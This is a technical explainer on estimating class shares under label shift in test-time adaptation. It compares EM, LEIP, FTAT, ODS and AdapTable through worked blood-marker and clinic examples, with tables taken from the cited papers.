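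EM therefore needs no threshold. An entropy filter discards patients whose class is unclear, while EM divides each of them between the classes. For example, a marker of zero is equally likely in ill and healthy people, and the original model gives a patient with that marker a 20% probability of illness. After the final correction, the patient counts as half ill and half healthy, which is right on average for such patients. A patient with a very high marker counts almost entirely as ill, whatever the current estimate of the shares. Confident predictions still have more influence on the estimated shares, but no class loses patients because the evidence for it is weak.

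Using the full probabilities also reduces noise. In the skewed example with 512 patients, the standard error is 3.0 points, versus 3.6 for the correction based on top classes. Chow (2022) proves in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* that another method, SELSE, has the smallest possible large-sample variance within a family that includes nearly all existing estimators, both confusion-matrix and EM types. In Chow's experiments, the improvement was largest when the target sample was much bigger than the source sample.

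Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion-matrix correction on an artificial two-class problem with 20 features. They trained small neural networks on 500 examples of each class and tested them on samples of 1,000, averaging over ten runs:

| True share | EM | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 80% | 77.3% | 73.9% |
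| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

EM was closer at every share, though at 50% neither method was off by more than a point. Both methods' estimates were too close to the source's balanced split. For the confusion matrix, a likely reason is that its error rates came from the training data, where the networks would have looked more accurate than they were. EM relied on its networks' probabilities, which were only approximately right.

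Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might settle on a solution that is only locally optimal. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that this cannot happen. EM maximises the likelihood of the target data, which is a concave function of the class shares, so any local maximum is also a global one. The starting point must still give every class a nonzero share, because prior correction keeps a zero share at zero. A hard count of confident predictions is therefore an unsafe starting point if it leaves a class empty.

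### Why calibration matters so much for EM

EM assumes the model's probabilities are correct. The overconfident version of the skewed model squares the odds it should report, so if half the target is ill, EM converges to about 39% instead of 50%. The confusion-matrix correction still gives exactly 50%, because squaring the odds doesn't change which class is more probable. EM is the most efficient method in theory, but it is more sensitive to miscalibration than the confusion-matrix correction.

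The usual correction is *temperature scaling*, which divides all the model's logits by one fitted number. Dividing by two would fully correct the overconfident blood-marker model. But Alexandari and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, temperature scaling often left the average prediction for a class above or below the class's true share, even with no shift. Because EM cannot distinguish such a bias from a real change in the shares, they also add a fitted constant for each class, a method they call *bias-corrected temperature scaling*. *Vector scaling* also gives each class its own multiplier. Both methods left much less bias than temperature scaling.

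They also set EM's source prior by averaging the model's predictions on held-out source data instead of counting labels. They prove that, with enough data and no shift, EM returns its starting shares only if the prior is set this way. With counted labels and a biased model, EM would estimate a shift where there was none.

All of these methods need labelled source examples to fit the extra numbers. A user who knows only the source prior can run EM but cannot check or correct the calibration that EM depends on.

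### LEIP: starting from the confident count

LEIP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses the confident count as a first guess and then adds the uncertain examples one at a time:

1. Select the confident predictions, with a threshold based on the lowest class recall, and count their top classes.
2. Sort the remaining examples from most to least confident.
3. Take the next example and apply prior correction, using the class shares counted so far.
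4. Add its corrected top class to the count, and update the shares.
5. When no examples remain, apply prior correction to the whole target with the final shares, and count the top classes again. This last count is the estimate.

The examples whose class is clearest join first, which is meant to stop errors from building up. Each step uses only the top class, so LEIP can tolerate somewhat wrong probabilities as long as the right class ranks first after correction. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage over EM, which averages the probabilities themselves.

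In the skewed blood-marker example, the later steps correct most of the error in the confident count. In a very large sample where half the target patients are ill, the confident subset alone gives an estimate of 24.7%. Adding the uncertain patients raises the estimate to 40.2%, and the final pass raises it to 45.2%. Starting from the stricter 0.95 threshold gives a confident count of only 16.4% but the same final estimate, because the patients between the two thresholds keep their original labels in either case.

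Yet LEIP also estimates a change when there is none. If 20% of patients are ill in both the source and the target, LEIP's estimate ends at 12.4%, while EM's stays at 20%. This happens because LEIP uses a hard count. Where the classes overlap, the most accurate decision for an ambiguous patient is usually the more common class, so counting decisions undercounts the rarer one. Correcting the prior with a share that is already too low then makes the undercount worse. Both effects should be small when the model separates the classes well.

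Zhang and colleagues tested LEIP on such data. On CIFAR-10 they drew 50 sets of random class shares for each strength of shift. At the strongest, one example they give has 44% of the images in a single class and almost none in six of the ten. The table shows the mean squared error in the class weights, multiplied by 1,000, with 2,500 labelled validation images:

| Method | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Bias-corrected temperature scaling | Vector scaling |
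|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | 50.1 | – | – | – |
| RLLS | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| EM | 14.1 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| LEIP | 12.6 | 7.6 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

Each class makes up about 10% of the source, so an error of 50.1 corresponds to a typical error of about 2.2 percentage points in a class's share, and an error of 2.1 corresponds to about half a point.

Calibration affects the error far more than the choice between LEIP and EM does. Bias-corrected temperature scaling cuts LEIP's error to a sixth and EM's to less than a quarter, while LEIP's error is at least about two thirds of EM's in every column. Without calibration, RLLS has a much lower error than both. Its error hardly changes from one column to the next, as we would expect of a method that measures the model's errors instead of assuming its probabilities are accurate.

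The small differences in the table are probably not reliable. LEIP's error with bias-corrected temperature scaling rose from 2.1 to 2.4 when the validation set grew from 2,500 to 4,000 images, even though more data should have lowered it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, LEIP did slightly worse than EM at the strongest shift when the model was uncalibrated or calibrated only with temperature scaling.

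The weights also depend on what the estimated target shares are divided by. The table follows Alexandari and colleagues in dividing by the model's average predictions on the validation images. When Zhang and colleagues divided by counted labels instead, the uncalibrated errors fell to 8.4 for EM and 7.2 for LEIP. With temperature scaling, they fell to 2.5 and 2.0, about as low as with bias correction. So part of the apparent benefit of bias correction comes from dividing by average predictions rather than counted labels. Calibration still cut LEIP's error by more than two thirds.

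None of these experiments tests the confident subset alone. Classify and count uses every prediction without correction, and LEIP's results come from the whole procedure. Zhang and colleagues do not report the class shares after step 1, so we can't tell whether the count of confident predictions was already accurate or whether the later steps corrected it, as they do in the blood-marker example.

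### FTAT's correction without labels

In FTAT, Zhou and colleagues try to correct the confident count using only target predictions. They group the batch by top class and average the probabilities in each group. Each average becomes one row of a matrix, Ĉ. They then multiply the confident count P̃ by the inverse of Ĉ and call the result, Ĉ⁻¹P̃, the "unbiased label distribution".

The formula looks like black-box shift estimation, but Ĉ contains the average probabilities the model gives when it predicts each class. It is computed without the true labels, so it is not a confusion matrix.

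Consider what the correction does to a soft count of all the data. Let h(k) be the share of examples whose top class is k. The average prediction over the whole batch is the average of the group averages, weighted by the size of each group:

average prediction = Σ h(k) × (row k of Ĉ) = Ĉᵀh,

where the T marks the transpose, the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying by the inverse of Ĉᵀ therefore gives back h. But h is just the hard count of all the predictions, which is classify and count. In the skewed blood-marker example, the correction would return 33.3% when half the patients are ill.

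No calculation from these predictions alone, including FTAT's, can guarantee the right answer. A model could make identical predictions at two hospitals with different numbers of ill patients, because it makes more mistakes at one than at the other. FTAT would compute the same matrix and the same shares for both. The claim that FTAT is unbiased does not follow from its formula, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method lacks a deep theoretical basis.

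Suppose instead that the model's probabilities were exactly right for the target. Row k would then be the true mix of classes among the examples predicted as k. The average prediction, Ĉᵀh, would already equal the true class shares, and applying the inverse would undo that correct estimate.

With the confident count in place of the full average, the result is no longer exactly classify and count. The eight patients from the earlier worked example show what happens. The four with "ill" as their top class have an average probability of illness of 0.725, and the four with "healthy" have 0.1875, so

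Ĉ = [0.725, 0.275; 0.1875, 0.8125].

The soft count of the five confident patients is 43% ill. Correcting it with the inverse of the transpose gives a share of (0.43 − 0.1875)/(0.725 − 0.1875) = 45.1%. Whatever the patients' true conditions are, this moves the estimate towards the 50% we get by counting the top classes of all eight patients.

The corrected share can also fall below 0% or above 100%, because confident predictions are more extreme than the group averages. If the threshold kept only patients G and H, whose average probability of illness is 0.075, the corrected share would be −21%. If a class is not the top prediction for any example in the batch, calculating its row requires dividing zero by zero, so the matrix cannot be computed.

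Zhou and colleagues' printed formula also wrongly inverts Ĉ instead of its transpose. Each row of Ĉ sums to one, but the columns generally do not, so multiplying by the inverse of Ĉ generally changes the total of the class shares. For the eight patients it gives 35.8% ill and 61.9% healthy, a total of 97.7%. Rescaling to 100% puts the ill share at 36.7%, below the original 43%, whereas the transposed version raises it. The softmax at the end of FTAT's update forces the shares to sum to one, so the output alone would not reveal the discrepancy. The missing transpose may be a misprint, so anyone reusing the method should check which matrix the code inverts.

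## Following the class shares over a stream of data

The corrections so far treat the target as one fixed collection. A deployed model usually receives its data in batches, and the class shares can change while it runs, so the estimate must change too.

### What smoothing gains and costs

A single batch gives a noisy estimate. For the balanced blood-marker model at a confidence threshold of 0.95, the estimate from a batch of 64 patients has a standard error of nine percentage points. Two successive batches could easily give estimates of 12% and 30% even if the class shares in the patient population had not changed.

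The usual remedy is an *exponential average*, which mixes each new estimate into a running one:

running estimate = (1 − α) × previous running estimate + α × batch estimate.

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. If the batches are independent and the true shares are constant, the noise in the running estimate settles at √(α/(2 − α)) times that of a single batch. With α = 0.1 the factor is 0.23, which reduces nine points of noise to about two.

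The price is delay. Suppose the true share of illness jumps from 20% to 60% and every batch estimate is exactly right from then on. After k batches the running estimate is 60% − 40% × (1 − α)^k:

| α | Noise, compared with one batch | After 1 batch | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 24.0% | 36.4% | 46.1% | 55.1% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 32.0% | 53.3% | 58.9% | 60.0% |
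| 1 (no smoothing) | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

With α = 0.1, the estimate takes seven batches to move halfway to a new class share. That is 448 patients in batches of 64 but 3,584 in batches of 512, so a value of α copied from another system is hard to interpret without that system's batch size.

Smoothing does not reduce bias. The skewed blood-marker model gave a confident count of 16.4% when half the patients were ill, and averaging a thousand such batches would still give 16.4%, with very little variation.

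With a confidence filter, smoothing the counts is also better than smoothing the shares, because it weights each batch by the number of predictions kept. Suppose the filter keeps 200 predictions from one batch, 40 of them "ill", and only ten from the next, six of them "ill". Averaging the two shares gives 40%, while pooling the counts gives 46/210, or 22%.

A *moving window* averages the most recent examples equally and forgets everything older. Wu, Guo and colleagues tried windows of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples in *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*. A window could be the best method on one stream and do poorly on another, especially if the class shares in the second stream followed a cycle as long as the window. If 20% of patients have flu for half the year and 60% for the other half, a one-year window gives 40% all year. On average, *online gradient descent* had the best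 accuracy. After each example, it moves the weights used for prior correction a small step in the direction that should lower the error rate, rather than averaging past shares.

### ODS: similar examples and a short queue

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *ODS*, built their tracker for streams of images. It assumes a source with equal class shares and processes each batch as follows:

1. Run the original source model on the batch and record its probabilities.
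2. Measure how similar the examples are to each other, using the internal features of the adapted model.
3. Multiply each example's probability for a class by a factor that grows with the support for that class among similar examples, then rescale. Repeat, since the neighbours' probabilities change too.
4. Add each example's top class to a queue and drop the oldest entries.
5. Use the class shares in the queue as the estimate.

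In step 3 the factor is exp(Σ s z), where s is the similarity to another example, z is that example's current probability for the class, and the sum runs over the batch. Suppose the model gives a patient a 45% probability of illness, and the sum is 1.2 for illness and 0.3 for health. The two products are 0.45 × e^1.2 = 1.49 and 0.55 × e^0.3 = 0.74, and normalizing them raises the probability of illness to 67%. ODS uses similar patients to adjust this prediction, which an entropy filter would have discarded.

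That only works if similar examples tend to share a class. Kim and colleagues plotted the internal features of models trained on two datasets and found clusters that matched the labels for images of digits but not for HELOC, the home-equity loan data. On data like HELOC, the more common predictions among neighbours may override the rarer ones. This would fit the earlier result that ODS's scores on HELOC matched those of a model that labels every example negative.

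The queue holds 20 labels per class. With ten classes that is 200 labels, or about three batches of 64, so ODS responds quickly. With two classes it is 40 labels, less than one batch, and a share near one half would have a standard error of about eight percentage points. FTAT's comparison on DIABETE used batches of 512, each enough to refill a 40-label queue more than 12 times. If the comparison kept the original queue length, the queue cannot be why ODS took several batches to become accurate there.

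The original tests used severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with selected classes appearing ten times as often as the others. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and true shares averaged 0.066 for ODS, against 0.134 for LAME and 0.135 for NOTE, an adaptation method designed for streams in which neighbouring examples are related. All three used the same queue, so the improvement came from better labels rather than more smoothing. Sampling accounts for some of the remaining divergence, because even 200 correct labels in ten classes would have an expected divergence of about 9/(2 × 200) = 0.02.

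### AdapTable: almost no memory

AdapTable, the method of Kim and colleagues, works on batches of 64 and never updates the classifier. For each batch it divides every prediction by the source prior, rescales it and averages the results. It then mixes in a running estimate, which starts at equal shares:

batch shares = 0.9 × average of the divided predictions + 0.1 × running estimate.

The published setting is α = 0.1. Here α is the weight on the *old* information, whereas in the exponential average above it is the weight on the new, so 90% of the estimate comes from the current batch. The method updates the running estimate with the same 90/10 split, using corrected predictions. If the batch averages were exact, a jump from 20% to 60% would produce 56% in the first batch and 59.6% in the second. The estimate follows changes quickly, but the mixing removes only about a tenth of the noise.

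Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the purpose. In batches of 64 patients drawn from a population where 20% are ill, the share who are ill varies with a standard deviation of five percentage points. An epidemiologist wants to average out that variation, but a system that corrects predictions on a stream where similar cases arrive together should follow it, because the current batch may really be unusual. In one test, Kim and colleagues put examples of the same class close together in time. On HELOC, AdapTable raised macro F1 (the average of the per-class F1 scores) from 31.6 to 56.1, while LAME lowered it to 29.0.

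The batch average is also biased, however. Dividing by the source prior makes the probabilities right for a population with equal class shares, and averaging them is the first round of expectation–maximisation started from equal shares. AdapTable does not iterate to convergence. In the blood-marker example, the divided predictions average 33.5% when 20% of patients are ill and 55.5% when 60% are, so a 40-point rise appears as a 22-point rise. Kim and colleagues found that their full procedure lowered the divergence from the true shares, batch by batch, on three tabular datasets. This is consistent with the calculation, since a partial correction can still be much better than none.

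### FTAT's equation 5

FTAT averages over time with a formula that looks like an exponential average but behaves very differently. Its equation 5 is

P̂ₜ = softmax(P̂ₜ₋₁ − α Ĉ⁻¹P̃ₜ),

where P̂ₜ₋₁ is the previous estimate and Ĉ⁻¹P̃ₜ is the new one, the confident count after the matrix correction. *Softmax* raises e to the power of each entry and divides by the total.

This update has two problems as a way of tracking class shares. The first is the minus sign, which moves the estimate away from the new batch. Suppose the previous estimate of the (ill, healthy) shares is (0.5, 0.5), the new one is (0.6, 0.4) and α = 0.1. Subtraction gives (0.44, 0.46), which softmax turns into (0.495, 0.505). The estimate has moved towards healthy, even though the new batch had more ill patients than healthy ones.

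The second is the softmax, which brings the entries closer together because they are already on the scale of probabilities. For example, it turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0.69, 0.31), and even (1, 0) into (0.73, 0.27). The formula applies softmax again at every batch, so the flattening accumulates.

Changing the sign alone would not repair the formula. Starting from 50%, with every new estimate at 60%, the possible versions give:

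| Update | After one batch | After many batches |
|---|---|---|
| As printed: subtract, then softmax | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| Add, then softmax | 50.5% | 51.0% |
| Add, then divide by the total | 50.9% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary exponential average | 51.0% | 60.0% |

With two classes and α = 0.1, the rule as printed always settles on a share between 45% and 55% if the new estimates are valid shares. The comparison below shows how it and the other trackers respond when a class's true share jumps from 20% to 60%. It assumes that every batch gives exact estimates, and it uses ten classes and batches of 64 for ODS and two classes for FTAT.

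| Tracker | Before the jump | 1 batch after | 2 after | 3 after | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential average, α = 0.1 | 20% | 24.0% | 27.6% | 30.8% | 60% |
| ODS queue | 20% | 32.8% | 45.6% | 58.4% | 60% |
| AdapTable | 20% | 56.0% | 59.6% | 60.0% | 60% |
| FTAT as printed | 53% | 51.0% | 50.0% | 49.5% | 49% |

A tripling of the class would appear as a slight decline.

Zhou and colleagues printed the same equation in both the AAAI and extended versions of the paper, so it is not a slip in just one of them. They cite temporal ensembling, a standard exponential average, as the basis for it. They may have meant P̂ₜ₋₁ − α(P̂ₜ₋₁ − Ĉ⁻¹P̃ₜ), which equals the exponential average and would explain the minus sign, but the softmax would still flatten the result.

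In the instructions released with their code, Zhou and colleagues say that FTTA.py defines the method and that the method takes the source prior as an input, but the instructions don't include the update rule. It is therefore unclear from the paper and the instructions whether the published results came from the printed formula or a different one, and anyone reusing FTAT should first check the sign and the normalisation in FTTA.py.

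The published results do not settle it either. On DIABETE, the source prior is 41.6% and the true target share is 49.4%. If α were zero, the new data would have no effect, yet repeated softmax would still move the estimate from 41.6% to 45.8%, 47.9%, 49.0% and 49.5% in four batches. Zhou and colleagues present this fast convergence as evidence of accurate tracking, but the formula would produce it without any data from the new patients.

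Classification accuracy could improve for a similar reason. If the estimate stays near one half, FTAT's prior correction does little more than divide out the source prior. On HELOC, where the positive share rises from 25.5% to 56.9%, that would correctly raise the odds of a positive label, by a factor of nearly three. Even so, the class-share module contributed little there. Removing it lowered FTAT's accuracy from 64.1% to 62.7%, still far above the unadapted model's 54.4%.

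### Feedback through corrected predictions

FTAT has another problem, which repairing equation 5 would not fix. It filters and counts predictions that it has already corrected with its previous estimate, so an error in that estimate can reinforce itself.

Expectation–maximisation has the same loop but still finds the right answer, because it counts every example. Adding a confidence filter breaks this. In the balanced blood-marker example with 20% of the target ill, a correct starting estimate of 20% led to a soft count of 15.8% at FTAT's threshold. If each new count replaces the last, correcting with 15.8% makes it even harder for ill patients to pass the filter, and the next count is about 13.7%. The estimate eventually settles near 11%, although the true share is still 20%.

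An exponential average would only slow this decline, which would still stop at the same 11%. FTAT's matrix correction and softmax would change the numbers, but neither adds information about the true labels that could restore the 20%.

An easy way to break the loop is to filter and count predictions with the source prior divided out, because these do not depend on the current estimate. The estimate then corrects only the predictions that the user sees. ODS comes close to this because its tracker starts from the source model's probabilities at every batch.

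### Entropy minimisation makes everything look confident

Many test-time adaptation methods, including FTAT, also train the model during use by *entropy minimisation*. After each batch, they adjust some of the model's parameters to lower the entropy of its predictions. This training uses no labels, so it makes wrong predictions more confident as well as right ones. A prediction of 0.65 has an entropy of 0.647, which is too high to pass FTAT's threshold. If training pushes the prediction to 0.75, its entropy falls to 0.562 and it passes, whether or not the patient is ill.

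Suppose adaptation squares all the odds of the balanced blood-marker model and changes nothing else, so that the model ranks patients exactly as before. The share of patients passing a threshold of 0.95 about doubles, from 32.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy among them falls from 97.9% to 93.6%. If 20% of the target patients are ill, the confident count's estimate of that share rises from 21.2% to 23.8%. A user watching the filter might well mistake the increase in confident predictions for an improvement.

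Much worse happens when the model starts to favour one class. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trained an image network on breast tissue slides from one hospital and adapted it to slides from others, where differences in staining and scanners change how the tissue looks. They also adapted a network to artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs. They recorded how often each network predicted each class before and after entropy minimisation:

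| Target data | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Photographs with moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Photographs with heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

At Hospital 5, the adapted model labelled every slide normal although half showed tumours, so counting its confident predictions would have given a tumour share of zero.

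Nielen and colleagues explain the collapse as a feedback loop. The change in the images moves some tumour slides across the model's decision boundary, so the model predicts too many normal slides. Entropy minimisation then pulls neighbouring slides to the same side, which increases the excess, and the next update starts from these worse predictions. They call the initial excess of one class *prediction bias* and regard it as the root cause of collapse.

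The table gives them limited support, since both collapses began with a large excess. At Hospital 4, by contrast, adaptation brought the predicted share of normal tissue from 13 points too high to less than three, so entropy minimisation can improve a count when the initial bias is mild. Four cases are too few to show how large the initial bias can be before adaptation stops helping, and a user without labels doesn't know that bias anyway.

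Their remedy weights each example's training loss by 1/(K × the predicted share of its class), where K is the number of classes. At Hospital 5, each "normal" slide would start with a weight of 0.59 and each "tumour" slide with 3.33, so the two groups influence the update equally. Nielen and colleagues report that this prevented collapse and matched or beat the best existing methods, but the weighting does not estimate the class shares. In a clinic where only 5% of patients are ill, the few "ill" predictions, including false alarms, would influence training as much as all the other predictions combined.

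### Forcing the labels to balance

Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, control the class shares of the training signal directly. A "student" model learns from labels supplied by a "teacher" model, whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's. To this they add SCALAR, which keeps a queue of the teacher's recent predictions (1,024 on ImageNet). SCALAR rescales these predictions, alternating between making each one sum to one and making the class totals match a target, which is equal shares by default. The student then learns partly from the rescaled predictions.

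They tested it on a stream of corrupted photographs in which 50 of the 1,000 classes supplied about 84% of the images, with a different set of dominant classes for each type of corruption. The table shows average error over three runs:

| Speed of adaptation | Without SCALAR | Equal shares as target | True shares as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 86.8% | 48.1% | 46.1% |
| Medium | 48.3% | 42.9% | 42.5% |
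| Low | 47.5% | 49.1% | 48.2% |

At high speed, two of the three runs without SCALAR collapsed, and none did with it. At low speed, where no runs collapsed, balancing raised the error slightly. Replacing equal shares with the true ones lowered the error by at most two points (last two columns), which is surprising because equal shares were badly wrong for this stream. Keeping the model stable seems to require much less accuracy in the class shares than reporting them does.

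Amar and Lindenbaum state that SCALAR is not meant to recover the class shares of the test data. Counting its balanced labels would give roughly the target shares the user had set. Other methods that balance classes during adaptation have the same drawback to some degree, so the labels used for training are a poor record of the class shares in the stream.

They also track the effective number of classes among the teacher's labels, which shrinks as a model approaches collapse. It would shrink in the same way if the stream actually narrowed to a few classes, so the adapted model's predictions alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

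### Counting with a frozen copy

The practical solution is to keep a frozen copy of the original model and run every batch through both it and the adapted model. The class counts are taken from the frozen copy's predictions, with a fixed confidence threshold and no prior correction, while people act on the adapted model's predictions.

Wu and colleagues prove that, under pure label shift, the original classifier and its confusion matrix give an unbiased estimate of the current class shares from a single unlabelled example, regardless of how the working classifier has since changed. Individual estimates can fall outside 0–100%. In the skewed blood-marker example, where the model labels 62.1% of ill patients and 4.5% of healthy ones as ill, one "ill" prediction gives a share of 166% and one "healthy" prediction gives −8%. When half the patients are ill, a third of the predictions are "ill",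 and the estimates average 50%. Using an adapted model instead would require a new confusion matrix after every update.

The user can also compare the adapted model with the frozen copy. If the frozen copy's count stays steady while the adapted model predicts fewer and fewer classes, the adaptation is the more likely cause. If both change together, the class shares or the inputs may have changed.

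Running a second model takes more memory and computing time. The extra time is modest when the system already trains the first model on every batch, because making a prediction takes less computation than updating parameters. In Zhou and colleagues' timings, ODS, which uses the source model's predictions alongside the adapted model's, took 12% longer than NOTE alone. In a system that only makes predictions, a second model of the same size would roughly double the computation.

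The larger drawback of a frozen model is that it never adapts to the new inputs, so its original errors remain. The 85% figure for normal tissue at Hospital 5 came from the model before any adaptation, so a frozen copy would have avoided the final 100% but would still have been 35 points too high. This is why ODS takes its similarities from the adapted model, even though its probabilities come from the source model.

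## When the inputs change as well as the class shares

Keeping a frozen copy of the model prevents adaptation from affecting the count, but a change in the inputs, such as a new scanner, can still affect it. If members of a class start to look different, the coverage and error rates measured on source data no longer hold. The user then doesn't know the ratio of coverages needed to convert the odds in the confident subset to the true odds, and can't estimate it from unlabelled data.

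### Two clinics with the same predictions

Suppose a developer tests a model on labelled source patients, using a fixed confidence threshold. Among ill patients, the model confidently labels 50% ill and 10% healthy, and its confidence falls below the threshold for the other 40%. Among healthy patients, the figures are 5%, 60% and 35%.

Two clinics then each run the model on 1,000 patients. Clinic A has 400 ill patients, and both its ill and healthy patients look as they did in the source data. Clinic B has 200 ill patients, but its new scanner makes some healthy lungs look diseased.

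| Outcome | Clinic A: ill | Clinic A: healthy | Clinic B: ill | Clinic B: healthy | Total at either clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently ill | 200 | 30 | 100 | 130 | 230 |
| Not confident | 160 | 210 | 80 | 290 | 370 |
| Confidently healthy | 40 | 360 | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The confident count is 230/630 = 36.5% at both clinics. Correcting with the source rates gives 40% at both, which is right for A but twice the true share for B. The correction does not reveal the error at B, because all three outcomes lead to the same 40%. The number of confident predictions does not reveal it either, since 630 patients pass the threshold at each clinic.

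A better model would not solve the problem. The two clinics could have identical sets of images, with a harmless condition at Clinic B producing the images that the disease produces at Clinic A. Any method that uses only the images would then have to give both clinics the same estimate, even though their disease rates differ.

The user therefore has to assume something about how the data changed. According to *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026), unlabelled inputs are enough when label shift holds and the source model is "well-conditioned", meaning its predictions separate the classes clearly enough for the correction to be stable. Clinic B's model is well-conditioned, but label shift does not hold there.

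### Different changes favour different estimators

Label shift keeps p(x|y) fixed, but some changes keep p(y|x) fixed instead. The mix of inputs changes, but patients with a given input are as likely to be ill as before. Suppose the clinic with the balanced blood-marker model now receives only patients whose marker is above zero, because another clinic screens them first. Of these patients, 84.1% are ill. The model's probabilities are still correct for each patient, so they also average 84.1%.

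Every other method fails in this example. Classify and count gives 100% because the model labels everyone with a marker above zero as ill, and the confident count also gives 100%. The confusion-matrix correction gives an impossible 123%. Expectation–maximisation (EM) ends at 100% because every marker above zero is more likely in an ill patient than in a healthy one.

A third kind of change breaks both assumptions. Suppose 20% of the target is ill and a new instrument reads 0.5 too high for everyone. The table compares the three cases, using very large samples and a minimum confidence of 0.95 for the confident count:

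| What changed | True share | Average of all probabilities | Classify and count | Confident count | Confusion-matrix correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class shares only | 20% | 33.5% | 29.5% | 21.2% | 20.0% |
| Only patients above zero arrive | 84.1% | 84.1% | 100% | 100% | 123% |
| Class shares and instrument | 20% | 45.6% | 43.3% | 47.8% | 40.3% |

The confident count goes from nearly right to the least accurate of the four estimates. The higher readings raise the coverage of ill patients from 33% to 51% and lower that of healthy patients from 33% to 19%, so the filter multiplies the odds of illness by 2.7. If the instrument read 0.5 too low instead, the confident count would be 7.7%. Classify and count would give 19.2%, but only because two errors cancel.

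González, Moreo and Sebastiani compared existing estimators under several kinds of shift and found none that was robust to all of them. Many that handled label shift well did worse under other kinds, so good results under label shift are not enough to justify choosing an estimator.

On HELOC, the home-equity loan data, a large change in class shares can easily be mistaken for label shift. Kim and colleagues explain that the benchmark splits applicants by an outside credit-risk score, with those above 63 in the source and the rest in the target. The positive share rises sharply from source to target, but the applicants within each class must also differ between the two, because their scores don't overlap. Even if the model never sees the score, other entries in a credit record are likely to be related to it, so label shift can hold only approximately on HELOC.

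### Confident errors

A strict confidence threshold is meant to exclude mistakes, but wrong predictions can still pass it when the model is overconfident on the target data. Kim and colleagues examined four neural-network designs on tabular data. All four were overconfident on the voting and hospital readmission tasks, and underconfident on HELOC, childhood lead exposure and diabetes diagnosis.

The readmission result matters most here because that task is probably the DIABETE dataset used as evidence for FTAT. If the model is overconfident there too, more predictions pass the threshold than should, and more of them are wrong than their probabilities imply. On HELOC, the problem is instead that few predictions pass, and Kim and colleagues warn that filtering by entropy can leave very few examples.

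They also describe the high entropy of tabular predictions as a bias towards underconfidence, but entropy alone cannot show that, because a calibrated model should also have high entropy when a task is hard. In their own results, the networks have high entropy on the readmission task and are still overconfident.

An early version of the AdapTable paper tests how much better calibration could help. It reports these scores, without naming the metric:

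| Method | HELOC | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.6 | 79.3 |
| AdapTable | 63.7 | 79.6 |
| AdapTable with oracle calibration | 90.1 | 84.7 |

The oracle raises the confidence of correct predictions and lowers that of incorrect ones, which requires information about which predictions are correct. With two classes, that is equivalent to having every true label. Ordinary calibration is much weaker, because a calibrated model still gets a fifth of its 80%-confident predictions wrong and calibration doesn't identify which ones. The 90.1 result therefore shows how much harm confident errors do on HELOC, but not what a calibrator without target labels could achieve.

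AdapTable's own calibrator tries to predict how much to trust each prediction from the way the inputs have changed. It works as follows:

1. For each column of the table, subtract the source average from the values in the current batch.
2. Feed these differences into a small network that combines information across columns.
3. Use the result and the model's logits to choose a temperature for each example, the number that divides its logits.
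4. Measure the gap between the top two calibrated probabilities, and treat a small gap as uncertainty.
5. Flatten the most uncertain quarter of the batch's predictions and sharpen the least uncertain quarter.
6. Average each prediction with a prior-corrected version of itself.

Step 5 sharpens confident predictions, including wrong ones, so prior correction changes them less. The amount of sharpening depends on how unequal the source classes are. With HELOC's 25.5% positive share, the formula multiplies the logits by about 2.3. A prediction of 0.90 in the least uncertain quarter becomes 0.993, and prior correction can then hardly change it.

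AdapTable's calibrator also has little influence on the estimated class shares, because calibrated predictions affect them only through the running estimate, which has a weight of 10%. The calibrator mainly determines which predictions the new class shares can change.

An ablation in the later version replaces the calibrator with two standard methods that fit a curve from the model's scores to observed frequencies. The scores are macro F1:

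| Calibration | HELOC | Voting | Hospital readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 38.2 | 77.3 | 60.2 |
| Platt scaling | 61.6 | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Isotonic regression | 61.3 | 74.3 | 58.0 |
| AdapTable's calibrator | 64.5 | 78.6 | 61.7 |

On HELOC, Platt scaling gives almost 90% of AdapTable's improvement, so most of the gain there does not depend on the new calibrator. On the other two datasets, both standard methods do worse than no adaptation, and AdapTable gains less than two points.

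### Confusion between particular classes

Some systematic errors come from the adaptation method. Many image networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale internal features using their mean and variance. A common adaptation method, BNAdapt, replaces the source mean and variance with those of the current test batch. This can remove the effect of a brighter scanner, but the batch mean also depends on the class shares.

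Suppose that, before classifying the blood marker readings, the clinic shifts each batch so that it averages zero, as the balanced source did. This removes an instrument error of any size, but it also removes most of the evidence that the class shares changed. When 20% of patients are ill, the true average is −0.6, so the adjustment adds 0.6 to every reading. Classify and count then gives an estimate of 46.5%, and the confident count at 0.95 gives 54.2%. When 5% of patients are ill, classify and count still gives 48.6%.

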